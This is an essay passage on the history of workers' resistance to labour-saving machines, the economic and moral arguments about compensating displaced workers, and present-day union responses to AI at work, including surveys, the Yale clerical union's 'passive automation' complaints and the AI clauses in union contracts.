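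The charge is more plausible on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, where the contract bars full automation, but even there it depends on automated terminals being faster. Unions can also hold a port back in other ways, such as keeping gangs large, as the Atlantic union did. Disputes can close ports too. Talks over the 2002 contract led to a ten-day shutdown of the whole Pacific coast, and the government had to get a court order to reopen it.

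### What decided the outcome

The workers who won good terms usually controlled something their employer could not do without. Newspapers needed hand compositors while installing linotypes, and Pacific shipping companies could get dock labour only from the union's hiring hall. At Wapping, by contrast, Murdoch had a second plant and another union ready to staff it. The labourers who threshed by hand were in an even weaker position. They could threaten a farmer's property, but he did not need their skill, since Caprettini and Voth note that horses, women and boys could work the machines.

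An employer who cannot replace workers may still be able to move the work. Television producers avoided the American musicians' 5 per cent charge by recording abroad, and shipping lines avoided registered British dockers by using Felixstowe. Records of some 27,000 American union elections between 1981 and 2005 show that a union victory did the most harm to a workplace when the firm could shift production elsewhere.

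Growing business helped workers keep their jobs, as it did for printers when newspapers added pages, but it also made organising less necessary. In the German study, works councils improved workers' chances of keeping their jobs only where employers could easily find replacements. Where labour was scarce, plants without a council kept their workers just as well. Workers therefore need a union or a council most when jobs are hard to find, which is also when employers are least likely to fear a strike.

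This is one reason the law matters so much. A German council can contest dismissals in a slump as well as in a boom, because its power comes from statute. British law favoured employers over both the machine-breakers and the Wapping strikers. American law allowed the Atlantic dockworkers to bargain for their 50-mile rule but then stopped the shipping lines from applying it.

Of these conditions, the employer's ability to do without the existing workers seems the most important, and the others matter mostly because they affect it. A boom makes replacements harder to find, and the law determines whether an employer may use them. This helps to explain why George Barnett found that union policy had little influence on displacement but much more on the pay of those who stayed. Although a union could make its members costly to replace during the changeover, the old machine would eventually become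 uncompetitive.

### Who paid for the delay?

Keeping a machine out can cost other people far more than it saves the workers. In the invented weaving workshop, the power looms cut the price of a piece of cloth by £4 and cost the ten skilled weavers £80 a week between them. Customers had been buying 100 pieces a week, so keeping the looms out would cost them at least £400 a week and deny the ten labourers their pay rise of £120. A royalty would protect the weavers for only £80. One defender of threshing machines claimed a similar advantage for them, saying they got ten per cent more corn out of the same crop than men with flails did.

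Protecting existing workers can keep other people from getting jobs. *Unions and Automation Risk* followed workplaces over time and found that automation could lead employers to hire more junior and unskilled production workers, but not where there was a union. *Robots and Unions* (2022) compared 28 advanced democracies between 1998 and 2019 and found that industrial employment among young and less educated workers fell more where unions were stronger. As the number of robots rose, unemployment among less educated people fell where unions were weak and stayed the same where they were strong. Countries differ in many other ways, so this comparison is suggestive at best, but the German plants fit the same pattern. Those with a works council kept more of their existing workers without employing more people overall, which suggests that they hired fewer newcomers.

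The best reply is that people need more time to adjust than the market gives them. Findeisen and colleagues found that younger workers who lost their jobs after robots arrived moved into new ones fairly smoothly, while older workers were more likely to stay unemployed. If a machine comes ten years later, many of the older workers will have retired. They also cite Beraja and Zorzi, who showed mathematically that a government should slow automation if displaced workers spend time unemployed and cannot borrow to cover it. Employers automate when it is profitable, without considering what those workers go through.

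Events in southern England after 1830 give this argument some support. According to Collins, the number of able-bodied men on relief in five Norfolk poor-law districts fell by a fifth between 1835 and 1840. Labourers who lost their threshing work at the end of the decade therefore had a better chance of finding other work than they would have had in 1830. But the rioters could not have known that farms would soon need more workers, and if the surplus of labour had lasted, delaying the machines would only have postponed the loss of work.

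Delaying a machine does more good when fewer new workers enter the trade in the meantime. Young men stayed away from the old craft of bootmaking in England while it shrank, but the B-men were recruited to the San Francisco docks just before the work changed.

The ability to delay machines also gave workers bargaining power. A royalty would have been a cheaper way to protect the weavers than keeping the looms out, but their employer had no reason to offer one unless they could delay the looms. The record companies likewise agreed to a royalty only after the musicians had refused to make new records.

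## Which moral arguments did workers make, and do they hold?

Bargaining power helps to explain what each group of workers got, but it doesn't settle whether they deserved more. Workers argued that a skill was a kind of property, that people harmed by progress should share its gains, that they should have a say in changes to their work, and that a trade ought to support a family. They also objected that machines produced worse goods or made the work worse.

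Most of these arguments would matter much less if displaced workers soon found equally good jobs. Economists have disagreed since the time of the Luddites about whether they do.

### Ricardo's change of mind

In 1821 David Ricardo, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, set out the view he had long held about machines and explained why he had given it up. He had reasoned that if a machine let knitters make four times as many stockings, but customers wanted only twice as many, half the knitters would have to leave. But the capital that had paid them would still exist, and its owner, wanting a profit on it, would hire people to make something else. Ricardo agreed with Adam Smith that people can eat only so much, but that their desire for clothes, furniture and houses has no obvious limit. He had therefore expected that wages would not fall and that workers would enjoy cheaper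 stockings like everyone else.

Economists still use this reasoning against people who assume that the amount of work is fixed, a mistake they call the lump of labour fallacy. Ricardo changed his mind because he noticed that an employer can spend the money for wages on a machine instead. He never assumed that the amount of work was fixed.

His example concerns an employer who farms and manufactures necessities. The employer has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 in the food and other necessities that support his workers for a year. Each year the workers produce £15,000 worth of necessities. The employer consumes £2,000 of this as profit and starts again with £13,000. Then one year he has half the men build a machine while the rest go on producing necessities.

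| | Ordinary year | Year the machine is built | Each year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available for wages at the start | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Value of machine built | None | £7,500 | None |
| Employer's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

The employer is no poorer. After taking his profit he still has £20,000, but £7,500 of it is now a machine, which cannot feed workers. If wages stay the same, the £5,500 of necessities he has left will support only 42 men for every 100 he employed before. With the machine's help, those men produce £7,500 a year. That covers their pay and his profit, so he has no reason to mind that total output has halved.

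Ricardo concluded that workers' belief that machinery often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error". But he did not want governments to discourage machines. He had imagined a sudden invention for the sake of clarity, but he thought that in practice employers adopted machines gradually and bought them mostly with new savings. He also expected cheaper goods to help employers save more and eventually hire more. If a country kept machines out, he argued, its capital would go abroad and employ nobody at home.

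Other economists treated Ricardo's example as an exception. Nassau Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), accepted that machinery could lower the general level of wages, but only in two cases. One was Ricardo's, in which workers build machines instead of producing goods for workers. The other was a machine that used up more of the goods workers live on than it produced. Ricardo gave a similar example, in which a farmer with a hundred men finds it profitable to give the food of fifty of them to horses. Freni and Salvadori (2019), in *Ricardo on machinery*, list economists from Knut Wicksell to Paul Samuelson who have since written about Ricardo's chapter.

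### Mill and Marx on finding new work

In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), John Stuart Mill rejected a popular argument for why displaced workers would find jobs. The argument was that when stockings become cheaper, people spend what they save on other goods and so create work elsewhere. Mill pointed out that dismissed workers have less to spend. If customers save £100 on stockings and the knitters lose £100 in pay, the knitters' reduced spending cancels out the customers' extra spending. New jobs also require new capital, which cheaper stockings do not immediately provide.

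Mill illustrated the danger with a farmer who pays his labourers 2,000 quarters of corn a year (a quarter was a measure of volume) and harvests 2,400. The farmer spends half his capital on a permanent improvement to the land, after which he needs only half as many labourers. If the land now yields 1,500 quarters, his profit rises from 400 to 500, while the labourers' pay falls from 2,000 to 1,000. Mill thought the farmer could replace the lost wages in "a few years" if he saved the extra 100 quarters every year, but it would take ten years, or about six if he reinvested the savings at the same rate of profit.

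Mill nevertheless believed that machines rarely harmed workers as a whole, even for a time. Ricardo had called the harm frequent, but the two agreed that employers usually introduced machines gradually and paid for them mostly out of new savings. Mill also thought that workers would benefit in the end, but he insisted that governments still had to help those who lost their jobs in the meantime. He thought nothing deserved legislators' attention more than the interests of workers "sacrificed to the gains of their fellow-citizens and of posterity". If investment in machinery grew so fast that it seriously reduced the funds for employing people, he wanted legislators to slow it down. He did not say how much displaced workers should receive or who should pay.

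Karl Marx, in *Capital* (1867), attacked the theory of compensation, the belief that a machine always frees enough capital to re-employ the workers it displaces. In his example, a carpet manufacturer spends £3,000 a year on raw materials and £3,000 on wages for 100 men. He dismisses fifty of them and spends their £1,500 on machinery, so nothing is left to employ them elsewhere. If the machinery costs only £1,000, the remaining £500 would pay about sixteen men, or fewer, since some of it must buy materials for them to work on. Mechanics get some work building the machine, but less than the carpet-makers lose, and they get no more until it wears out. The fifty carpet-makers also buy less food and clothing, so other people may lose their jobs too.

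Marx unfairly included Mill among the economists who held this theory. Mill had rejected as "necessarily fallacious" the argument that machinery could not hurt workers as a whole, even temporarily. He and Marx disagreed more about how often machinery hurt workers than about whether it could.

The carpet example does not settle that question, because in it the factory makes no more carpets than before. Marx observed that machines usually raise output enormously, and that this can create work in other industries. Cheap machine-spun yarn, for instance, raised the earnings of handloom weavers until the power loom arrived. But he thought entirely new industries employed few people. In the 1861 census for England and Wales, he counted 94,145 workers in gas, telegraphs, photography, steam navigation and railways, compared with more than 1.2 million servants. These industries were still young, so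 the count was a poor guide to how many people they would eventually employ.

Marx was more persuasive about who gets the new jobs. He argued that a worker trained for one narrow task is worth little in another trade, and that young people arrive every year to compete for the vacancies. The evidence on telephone operators fits this well, since younger women found other work while many of the displaced operators did not. Brookings' *Understanding the impact of automation on workers, jobs, and wages* similarly accepts that consumers' extra spending creates jobs, but it counts both displaced workers and those who then have to compete with them as losers. The number of jobs is not fixed, so workers were wrong if they thought machines must cause permanent mass unemployment, but new jobs for other people do not compensate the workers who lost theirs.

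### Could the winners pay the losers?

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a way to judge changes that help some people and hurt others. Under the Kaldor-Hicks test, a change is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never actually pay them.

Suppose a new crane makes imported goods cheaper. Ten thousand households each save 10 pence a week, or £1,000 in total, and four dockworkers each lose £150 a week, or £600 in total. If each household gave the dockworkers 6 pence a week, the dockworkers would lose nothing and each household would still be 4 pence better off. The crane therefore passes the test, even if the households give the dockworkers nothing.

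The test is useful because a machine can be profitable without passing it. In Ricardo's example, the employer is content with a machine that brings him the same £2,000 as before, while his workers lose £7,500 in pay. The outcome can still be unfair when a machine passes the test, because passing shows only that there is enough money for compensation, if fairness requires it.

Its defenders can reply that people who lose from one machine gain from many others, so everybody comes out ahead over a lifetime and nobody has to work out who owes what to whom. This is reasonable for small losses. But a dockworker who loses £150 a week would need 1,500 other inventions, each saving his household 10 pence a week, to break even. The test also treats a pound as equally important to everyone, although a family could lose its home if its income fell by £150 a week and nobody would notice the loss of 6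 pence.

### Is a skill property?

The Pacific dockworkers' leaders talked about selling their members' "property rights" in the work rules, and English craftsmen had often thought of skill as a kind of property. On this view, a craftsman earns his skill through years of badly paid apprenticeship, and nobody should destroy what another person has earned without compensating them. A machine that anyone can run destroys the value of the skill, so the people who profit from the machine owe the craftsman that value. George Barnett valued a craft by adding up the extra pay its members could expect, and his method would give a figure for the debt.

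But the machine does not take away the skill itself. A cropper could still finish cloth by hand after the shearing frame arrived, though for less money, and nobody has a right to a fixed price for his labour. Other property works the same way. If a railway draws travellers away from a coaching inn, the innkeeper still owns the inn, and the railway company does not owe him for the lost customers. A craftsman's pay had also depended partly on keeping women and unapprenticed men out of his trade, so compensating him for all his lost pay would mean paying him for that exclusion.

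The property argument is more convincing when a law or contract had supported the old pay. Tudor law required a young man to serve a seven-year apprenticeship to enter the trade. When Parliament dropped the rule, he could fairly complain that the state had made him invest in an apprenticeship and then let it lose its value. But that was a complaint against Parliament, not against the owner of a shearing frame. The English croppers got no compensation, whereas British dockers who lost their jobs when Parliament abolished their Scheme could get a payment.

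The Pacific longshoremen had a better claim against their employers, who had accepted many of the work rules in negotiated agreements and wanted to be released from them. The threshing labourers had no apprenticeship, charter or contract. They were among the poorest workers who fought machines, yet under the property argument they were owed the least, which is a good reason not to base the case for compensation on property alone.

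### Who should bear the cost of progress?

The Pacific union called part of its fund the men's "share of the machine", and the argument behind this phrase also applies to the threshing labourers. Many people gain from a machine, while most of the losses fall on a few who did not choose it. This is unfair, at least when the gains are large enough to cover the losses, so those who gain should give part of their gains to those who lose.

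A pamphleteer calling himself "An Old Weaver" replied to the Luddites that cheap goods benefited thousands of people. He was right, and displaced workers are consumers too. But this is a reason to install the machine, and it doesn't rebut the union's argument, which already assumes that there are gains to share.

It is harder to explain why machines should be a special case. A baker who loses her customers to a better bakery gets no compensation, and neither does a factory worker who loses his job to foreign competition. One reply is that the baker chose to risk her money in the hope of profit, whereas a worker's whole living may depend on one trade. But many small shopkeepers have no more to fall back on than a weaver, and the factory worker did not choose the risk. If the argument for compensation is sound, it seems to apply to nearly everyone who loses a living through no fault of their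 own.

In *Automation, unemployment, and insurance* (2022), the political philosopher Tom Parr does not treat losing a job to a machine as morally different from losing it for other reasons, and he would welcome his conclusions applying more widely. He borrows a method from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined a disease that strikes people at random after forty. Dworkin thought that if everyone under forty had a fair chance to insure against it, each person would later be entitled to the cover they had chosen.

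Parr asks what insurance people would buy against losing their jobs to machines. To make the choice fair, he supposes that everyone has the same amount to spend and gets the same terms. He also supposes that they know the average risk but not their own, and understand what each policy would cost and do. Since no such market exists, the government has to estimate what most people would choose and provide at least that much.

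Because people work mainly for money, they would want unemployment benefits, which the government could fund from income tax. But Parr points out that most people also value using a skill, the company of colleagues and the respect they get from having a job. He therefore expects them to want insurance that also covers retraining and government policies that create new jobs. In a footnote, he adds that a basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would probably be popular too.

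He doubts that people would choose a tax on automation to keep their existing jobs, unless machines were spreading far faster than they were when he wrote. Such a tax would make everyone give up some of the benefits of better machines, including less unpleasant work. Parr (2022) similarly concludes in *Automation, Unemployment, and Taxation* that society can welcome automation if it creates new work opportunities to compensate the people whose livelihoods automation destroys.

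This approach avoids a difficulty with the best-known modern theory of justice, in which John Rawls held that inequalities are acceptable only if they do as much as possible for the worst-off. Suppose a government can afford either retraining or higher benefits for displaced workers, but not both. Retraining gives them a better chance of a job with some responsibility, and benefits give them more income. Rawls's principle does not settle how to weigh that chance against the extra income, so Parr would go by the workers' own preferences.

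Retraining may still be poor compensation for someone near the end of a career. The Leeds petitioners of 1786 asked who would feed their families during a second apprenticeship, and Parr admits that a new job can only partly make up for the old one. But people buying his imaginary insurance could choose different cover for losing a job at thirty and at sixty. The Pacific dockworkers' agreement similarly gave cash to men near retirement and promised work to younger ones.

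Parr's argument would probably not justify paying a skilled weaver his full former wage, because most people would not want to pay the premiums for that much cover. It also makes compensation the duty of the whole society, through taxes, rather than of the employer who buys the machine. A royalty can still be a practical way to collect the money, since it takes a little from each unit at the point where the savings arise.

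Some philosophers have tried to show that people with opposed political views should agree on helping displaced workers. Howard Nye (2020), in *Technological Displacement and the Duty to Increase Living Standards*, argues that Rawls's theory and Robert Nozick's libertarian theory both require political action to help these workers. This would be surprising in Nozick's case, because he thought people were generally entitled to keep whatever they had acquired through fair exchange.

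### Should workers have a say?

Compensation can come too late, or from people who never asked the workers what they wanted. Many unions therefore demanded a part in deciding whether and how to install machines. They argued that people should have a say when someone with power over them makes a decision that could disrupt their lives. Installing a machine is often such a decision, so an employer should not make it alone.

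An employer can object that this principle would give a say to almost everybody, since customers, suppliers and people looking for work may also be affected, and that only the owner is risking money on the machine. Workers who did have a say sometimes used it against outsiders. Atlantic dockworkers claimed the work of packers at inland depots, and the San Francisco union kept the B-men out of a vote on their own future.

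Workers still have a special claim to a say, because they must obey the employer's orders and often cannot leave without a serious loss, whereas a dissatisfied customer can go to another shop. This say does not have to be a veto. German works councils, for example, helped people keep their jobs without keeping robots out. The treatment of the B-men is an argument for giving more people a vote, since they were workers under the same orders as everyone else.

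Parr's theory in *Justice in the Labor Market* (Blog of the APA, 2025) supports this demand. He argues that, within limits, governments should try to give people equal bargaining power in the labour market, which would let them negotiate for what they most wanted, such as higher pay, regular hours or more interesting work. If people decided that equal bargaining power would mean giving up too much, the government should instead protect them from the specific disadvantages of having less power. He contrasts this with a rival approach that focuses on protecting workers from certain harms they can't avoid because they need a job.

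By this standard, the English machine-breakers had a very strong complaint, since most of them could neither vote nor lawfully organise for higher pay. The theory implies that their agreement to the prices they got did not justify those prices. It does not imply that they should have kept their old prices, because fair bargaining might have led to lower prices with some compensation.

### Must a trade support a family?

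The cotton weavers who asked Parliament for a minimum wage in 1808 argued from need. They thought a man who worked full time at his trade should be able to support a family, and that if competition from machines or anything else pushed his pay below that level, somebody ought to hold it up.

An employer cannot go on paying £40 a week for work that brings in £32, however many children the worker has. If a law fixes the price of hand-woven cloth above that of machine-made cloth, customers will stop buying it and the weavers will earn nothing. Households also differ in what they need, so no single price will be right for everyone.

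Unions later used the idea of a family wage to argue specifically for men's pay, which did little for women who supported families themselves. Many households, for example, had relied on women's earnings from hand spinning. A rule that reserved well-paid work for male breadwinners would have protected some families by keeping those that depended on women's wages poor.

But a family still has needs when its trade can no longer meet them. The weavers' argument supports a minimum income for every household, from wages where possible and from public money where not, rather than a fixed price for one kind of work. English parishes already accepted some responsibility of this sort when they supported labourers without work.

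### Worse goods and worse work

The framework knitters said that cut-up stockings were bad stockings, and the musicians' union said that recorded music debased the art. On this view, a trade owes its customers good work. If a machine can make only inferior goods, an employer who uses it cheats the public and ruins the trade's reputation, so honest workers are entitled to resist.

The obvious reply to workers' complaints about quality is that customers can decide for themselves. A family that could not afford a seamless stocking might reasonably prefer a cheap one with a seam to none, and cinema audiences evidently liked sound films. Workers also had an interest in finding fault with the machines' products, so their claims should be checked carefully.

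The knitters had a better case when buyers could not tell good stockings from bad. A cut-up stocking might look fine in the shop and lose its shape later, so sellers of good stockings would struggle to get a fair price. This justifies honest labelling or inspection, which the knitters' old charter had provided for, but not breaking frames. It also gives no reason to object once a machine makes goods as well as a person can.

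Complaints that machines make work worse are harder to dismiss, because workers know first-hand what the work is like. *Productive Justice in the ‘Post-Work Future’* points out that most people spend more time at work than on anything else, so changes to that work can greatly affect how well their lives go. If a machine makes a job duller, harder or more dangerous, the people doing it are harmed in a way that the product's price does not reflect. That gives them a claim to better conditions or more pay.

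Machines do not always have this effect. In the coal mines they raised more dust, but by 1963 the Pacific dockworkers' union was demanding machines to spare its members heavy lifting. Marx thought the difference lay in who controlled the machine. He believed that machinery in itself shortened hours and lightened labour, but that employers used it to lengthen the day and make people work harder. The dockworkers' experience partly supports him, since their work became harder when employers were free to set bigger loads, often before any machine arrived.

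Philosophers disagree about whether governments should try to protect good work. Richard Arneson once objected, in a passage Parr quotes, that a right to meaningful work favours people who want satisfying jobs over those who would rather have something else, though he later abandoned the objection. Some people would gladly do a dull job for more money or free time. This is a much bigger problem for laws that prescribe what good work must be like than for collective bargaining, in which workers can decide how much pay to give up for a lighter load, though the majority may still make a choice that is bad for the minority.

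### Could one generation sell the rules?

Eric Hoffer's objection to the Pacific agreement of 1960 was about what workers owe one another, whereas the arguments above are about what employers or the public owe workers. Hoffer was a conservative longshoreman and, according to LAWCHA's *The Right's Working-Class Philosopher* (2014), the best-known working-class writer in postwar America. Carlsson quotes him, without giving a date or source, as saying that his generation had "no right to give away, or sell for money" conditions it had inherited from an earlier one.

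The argument is that the members of 1960 were like trustees. The strikers of 1934 had won control over hiring and work for everyone who would ever work on the docks. People who inherit something also meant for others may use it, but may not sell it and keep the money. On this view, the members of 1960 took what partly belonged to their successors, because they sold their rules for payments that only they could receive. LAWCHA notes that Hoffer had time to write only because a powerful left-wing union represented him, so he had reason to value those rules.

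In Dissent's *The West Coast Longshore Contract*, supporters of the agreement complained that the critic Harvey Swados had dwelt on its faults and left out its benefits. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks the men got too little, but it does not answer Hoffer, because a higher price would not have satisfied him.

A better reply is that the rules would not have kept their value. A limit on sling loads is worth nothing to a young longshoreman if cargo no longer travels in slings. If the union had refused to sell the rules in 1960, the next generation might have inherited rules for work that no longer existed, and no money. The men of 1960 had also defended the rules through many stoppages, so the rules were partly their own achievement. And if no generation could change what it inherited, the strikers of 1934 would have set working conditions on the docks permanently.

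But trustees who sell a property that is losing value are supposed to invest the proceeds for everyone with a claim to the property. The Pacific union reserved the money for men fully registered when it signed, leaving out even the B-men already working beside them. Hoffer was probably wrong that the rules could not be sold, but right that later workers had an interest in them. The Atlantic union respected that interest better, with a royalty that later recruits could share.

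## What do workers object to in AI, and what have unions won?

Many people complain that AI produces poor results, much as the English framework knitters complained about bad stockings, and AI is making fewer mistakes. But some people would object to AI in certain jobs even if it worked better and cost less. How common these principle-based objections are matters to unions, because the next version of the software may fix the problems behind the other complaints.

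### Would better AI change people's minds?

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School put this question to 2,357 American adults. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarises their October 2025 working paper. Each person rated a sample of jobs from 940 occupations twice, first considering AI as it was at the time, then imagining AI that did the job better than a human and at a lower cost.

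People supported automating 30 per cent of the occupations (about 280) in the first round and 58 per cent (about 545) in the second. They resisted replacing clerks, data entry keyers and transport planners mostly because of how AI performed, and their resistance faded once they imagined it performing well. But they still opposed automating a small group of jobs, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists. Friis and Riley devised a scale for moral repugnance, the sense that using AI for something is wrong whatever the benefits, and people found AI repugnant in these jobs. Such jobs made up only a small part of the 42 per cent of occupations that people did not support automating even in the second round.

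The same people answered both questions, so the rise can't come from comparing different groups. But they could see what had changed between the questions, and some may have given the answer they thought was expected. The imagined AI was also both better and cheaper, so the results don't show which of the two caused the rise. AI has become much more capable since the survey, so the 30 per cent figure is probably out of date.

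The main limitation for a history of workers' objections is that people were mostly judging other people's jobs. A bookkeeper may be happy for AI to replace cashiers but not bookkeepers. As a machine improves, the public has less reason to object to it, but the workers whose jobs it does have more reason, because a clumsy machine is not much of a threat to them.

### People who would not be persuaded

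The psychologist Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues studied how far people treat AI as a moral question, starting with 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024. In a summary in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence*, they report that headlines moralised AI slightly more than genetically modified food or vaccines, and that this moralising rose most sharply in the weeks after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. The headlines show how journalists wrote about AI, but not how many readers agreed.

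The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans. Most of those who opposed AI said they would still oppose it even if it proved safe and beneficial. The abstract of an earlier version, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, reports this result for AI-generated art, AI companions and legal AI, three of the four uses they asked about. People who objected to one use on moral grounds also tended to object to the others. The researchers concluded that people start with a general moral attitude to AI and find practical reasons for it afterwards.

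The researchers also had data on how much people used AI. A person whose moralisation score was one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation measures how widely scores vary) used AI 42 per cent less. In some cases the researchers had measured the attitude as much as 573 days before the behaviour. But the order of events doesn't prove that moral conviction kept people away from AI. Someone who distrusts technology companies, for example, might both moralise AI and avoid it.

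Refusing to change one's mind is also weaker evidence of unreasoning conviction than the researchers suggest, because calling AI "beneficial" doesn't specify who benefits. An illustrator whose clients now generate their own pictures could accept that AI is safe and helps most people, and still oppose it because it harms her. An English weaver could have objected to cheap cloth for the same reason.

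### Do the two studies conflict?

Their results can both be true, because Friis and Riley counted occupations and de Mello's group counted opponents. Suppose that 40 of 100 people support using AI for some job and 60 oppose it, and that 35 of the opponents say nothing would change their minds. Those 35 are most of the opponents, but if the other 25 change their minds when AI improves, support rises to 65 and the job becomes one that most people would automate.

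The studies also asked about different things. People are more likely to have moral feelings about art and companionship than about data entry. It is also easier to give an imagined machine a new rating than to tell a researcher that your principles depend on how well the machine works.

Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance to AI depends on what people think it can do, while de Mello's group thinks that resistance has moral roots. The first conclusion seems safer for the public as a whole. Michael Inzlicht, the psychologist whose laboratory produced the group's study, stresses in an introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's essay *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026) that people who moralise AI are a minority. To settle the matter, researchers would have to ask the same people both kinds of question about the same jobs, preferably including the respondents' own.

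### What unions report

Unions have polled people about AI at work more directly. In May 2026 the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, released a poll that it had commissioned from David Binder Research. It tested support for the federation's own programme on AI. People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI* lists some of the results:

- 95 per cent wanted a human to make the final decision on anything that affects an individual worker's employment
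- 94 per cent thought employers should tell workers if AI is monitoring them
- 85 per cent wanted workers to have a say in how technology for their work is designed

People's World, a left-wing news site, reports a sample of 1,164 registered voters, including extra union members. Digital Watch's *Workers demand human oversight as AI reshapes workplaces in USA* reports 1,588. The published margin of error, 2.9 percentage points, fits the smaller figure.

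A union federation has an interest in these results, and the poll did not state what the protections would cost. Nearly everybody will agree that a human should make the final decision on hiring if nobody mentions the cost of having people read every application. The AFL-CIO's *New Polling* also contrasts the 94 per cent with the 7 per cent of workers whose employer had disclosed how or when AI monitored them. Some of the other employers may have had nothing to disclose because they did not use AI for monitoring. Although the press release claims that people "overwhelmingly trust unions" on AI, only 38 per cent rated them positively. That was still more than the Democrats (17 per cent), the Republicans (10) and employers (6) put together.

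The poll is good evidence that workers want to know what AI is doing to them, but it gives little information about what they have experienced. The union of clerical and technical workers at Yale University published a report in October 2026 that is more useful on this point.

### "Passive automation" at Yale

In August 2024 Yale committed $150 million over five years to AI. Some of the money paid for Clarity, a platform that gives staff access to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The union Local 34-UNITE HERE argues in *Artificial University* that AI is shrinking clerical work through "passive automation", in which an employer gives more of the work to software and does not replace people who leave.

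Tamera Sternberger, who works in fundraising, used to spend weeks writing and revising appeals to donors. She told the union that her managers now do nearly all of this with AI, while she moves equipment and sets up rooms for events. In Deminne (2026), *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs*, she estimates that writing and editing had been at least half of her job. She is still employed but has lost the skilled part of her work. Dana Greene, an administrative assistant, said that her manager encouraged her to ask the Clarity software about travel policy before asking a person. The union asks who would be responsible if the software gave her a wrong answer that led to an expensive mistake.

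Yale says using AI is voluntary. But one anonymous member described it as "a mandatory and non-negotiable part of my job" by April 2025, and some job advertisements now ask for experience with AI. At a rally on 14 October, another member said she was doing work that three people used to do and needed Clarity to keep up.

These accounts show how AI can change a job without abolishing it. The union's figures are less conclusive about whether AI is reducing the number of jobs. Its membership fell from a peak of 4,112 in April 2025 to 3,933 by the time of the report, a drop of 4 per cent. But a university may also leave posts empty to save money, and the membership count does not show how much of the fall was due to AI. In a March 2025 union survey, 719 of the 2,455 members who replied (29 per cent) said that their department used AI or automation. That question also covered older kinds of automation,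 and it did not cover job losses.

Unions have often treated attrition as a good outcome. The Pacific dockworkers and the New York printers both agreed to let their numbers shrink through retirement in exchange for money or lifetime jobs. The Yale union complains that the university is shrinking its workforce the same way without giving workers anything in return, and that the people who remain must do the extra work. Both complaints are reasonable if AI is the cause.

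### Other complaints

Clerical workers in New York City have also complained of deskilling. Henry Garrido, the executive director of their union, DC 37, raised the issue in testimony to a state senate committee in January 2026. The union's *Making AI Work for Labor* (2026) argues that when an employer has machines make the decisions, workers' expertise and discretion go to waste.

Journalists have objected to poor work published in their employer's name. Kristine Sherred, a reporter at the Tacoma News Tribune, found a rewritten version of a colleague's feature about a man who takes his golden retriever out in a motorcycle sidecar. The new version lacked the original's charm and the colleague's byline. According to a Northwest Labor Press article quoted by Phillips in *What We're Reading*, the paper's owner, McClatchy, had put the story through an AI tool that repackages articles for different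 audiences. The missing byline is a separate grievance from the quality of the writing, which better software might improve.

Some complaints are about safety. Toronto's public libraries have introduced opening hours without staff. Brandon Haynes, president of the library workers' union, told a panel on automation held by York University's Global Labour Research Centre that people had collapsed in these libraries and lain unconscious for a long time before anyone found them. He also described children slipping in behind adults and finding nobody to help them (GLRC, 2026). The librarians had been looking after people as well as lending books, and a machine that handles loans replaces only the lending.

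Other workers fear for their bargaining power. Aaron Novik, an organiser at Amazon, told AFP for *US labor unions fight to contain AI disruption* (2025) that withholding labour was one of the only tools workers had, and asked what would happen when AI took it away. When graduate students at Boston University went on strike in 2024, a dean suggested that professors could use tools like ChatGPT to give feedback on assignments or run discussions. New Labor Forum reports that students and faculty were outraged. A strike is less of a threat if the employer believes that AI can do the strikers' work, whether or not it can.

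Few of the unions' official demands reject AI on principle. The AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a future in which new technology makes work "better and safer, with good union jobs". The Communications Workers of America, quoted in Tech Policy Press's *How Major Labor Unions Are Positioning on AI*, refuses to accept that AI's effects are "inevitable or pre-determined", an argument for bargaining over AI rather than abolishing it. QUFA's *Digital Bargaining Report* (2026), from the faculty union at Queen's University in Ontario, comes closer to an objection on principle. It argues that academic freedom includes the freedom not to use technology. That argument would hold however good the technology became, but it still leaves each professor free to use AI.

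### What the contracts say

The AI clauses that unions have won fall into five kinds. Many contracts combine several of them.

| Kind of clause | What the employer agrees to | Workers who have one |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell the union about a new use of AI | Yale clerical staff, Kaiser Permanente health workers, screenwriters |
| Consent | Ask the worker, or negotiate with the union, first | Actors, screenwriters, ZeniMax game workers |
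| Pay | Pay the worker for a particular use of AI | Actors |
| Job security | Not use AI to replace people | Eastern Illinois University staff, booksellers in Washington, ZeniMax game workers |
| Ban | Not use AI for a particular task | Atlantic coast dock clerks |

**Notice** is the mildest demand, because an employer can give notice and then do as it likes. A 2022 agreement requires Yale to give its unions 90 days' notice before introducing technology that could substantially alter their members' work. The clerical union says Yale never gave this notice for Clarity, and has filed a grievance that may go to arbitration. At the end of October 2026, Yale's unions were still asking for stronger protections in their next contracts (Glesby 2026, *Yale labor unions push for AI protections*).

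The most elaborate agreement of this kind covers about 62,000 nurses, technicians and other workers at Kaiser Permanente, an American health insurer that runs its own hospitals. Hundreds of nurses had protested against AI outside Kaiser's San Francisco hospital in April 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Kaiser Permanente workers rally for AI job protections*. When union leaders met managers before the talks in February 2025, some feared for jobs, but others were already using AI in their work.

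Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026), in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, watched a group of union and management representatives discuss AI for more than 150 hours. The two sides disagreed mainly about when workers should become involved. The unions wanted to take part from the start, when managers decide which problem they want technology to solve. Management replied that early plans were often confidential and that too many people made such decisions.

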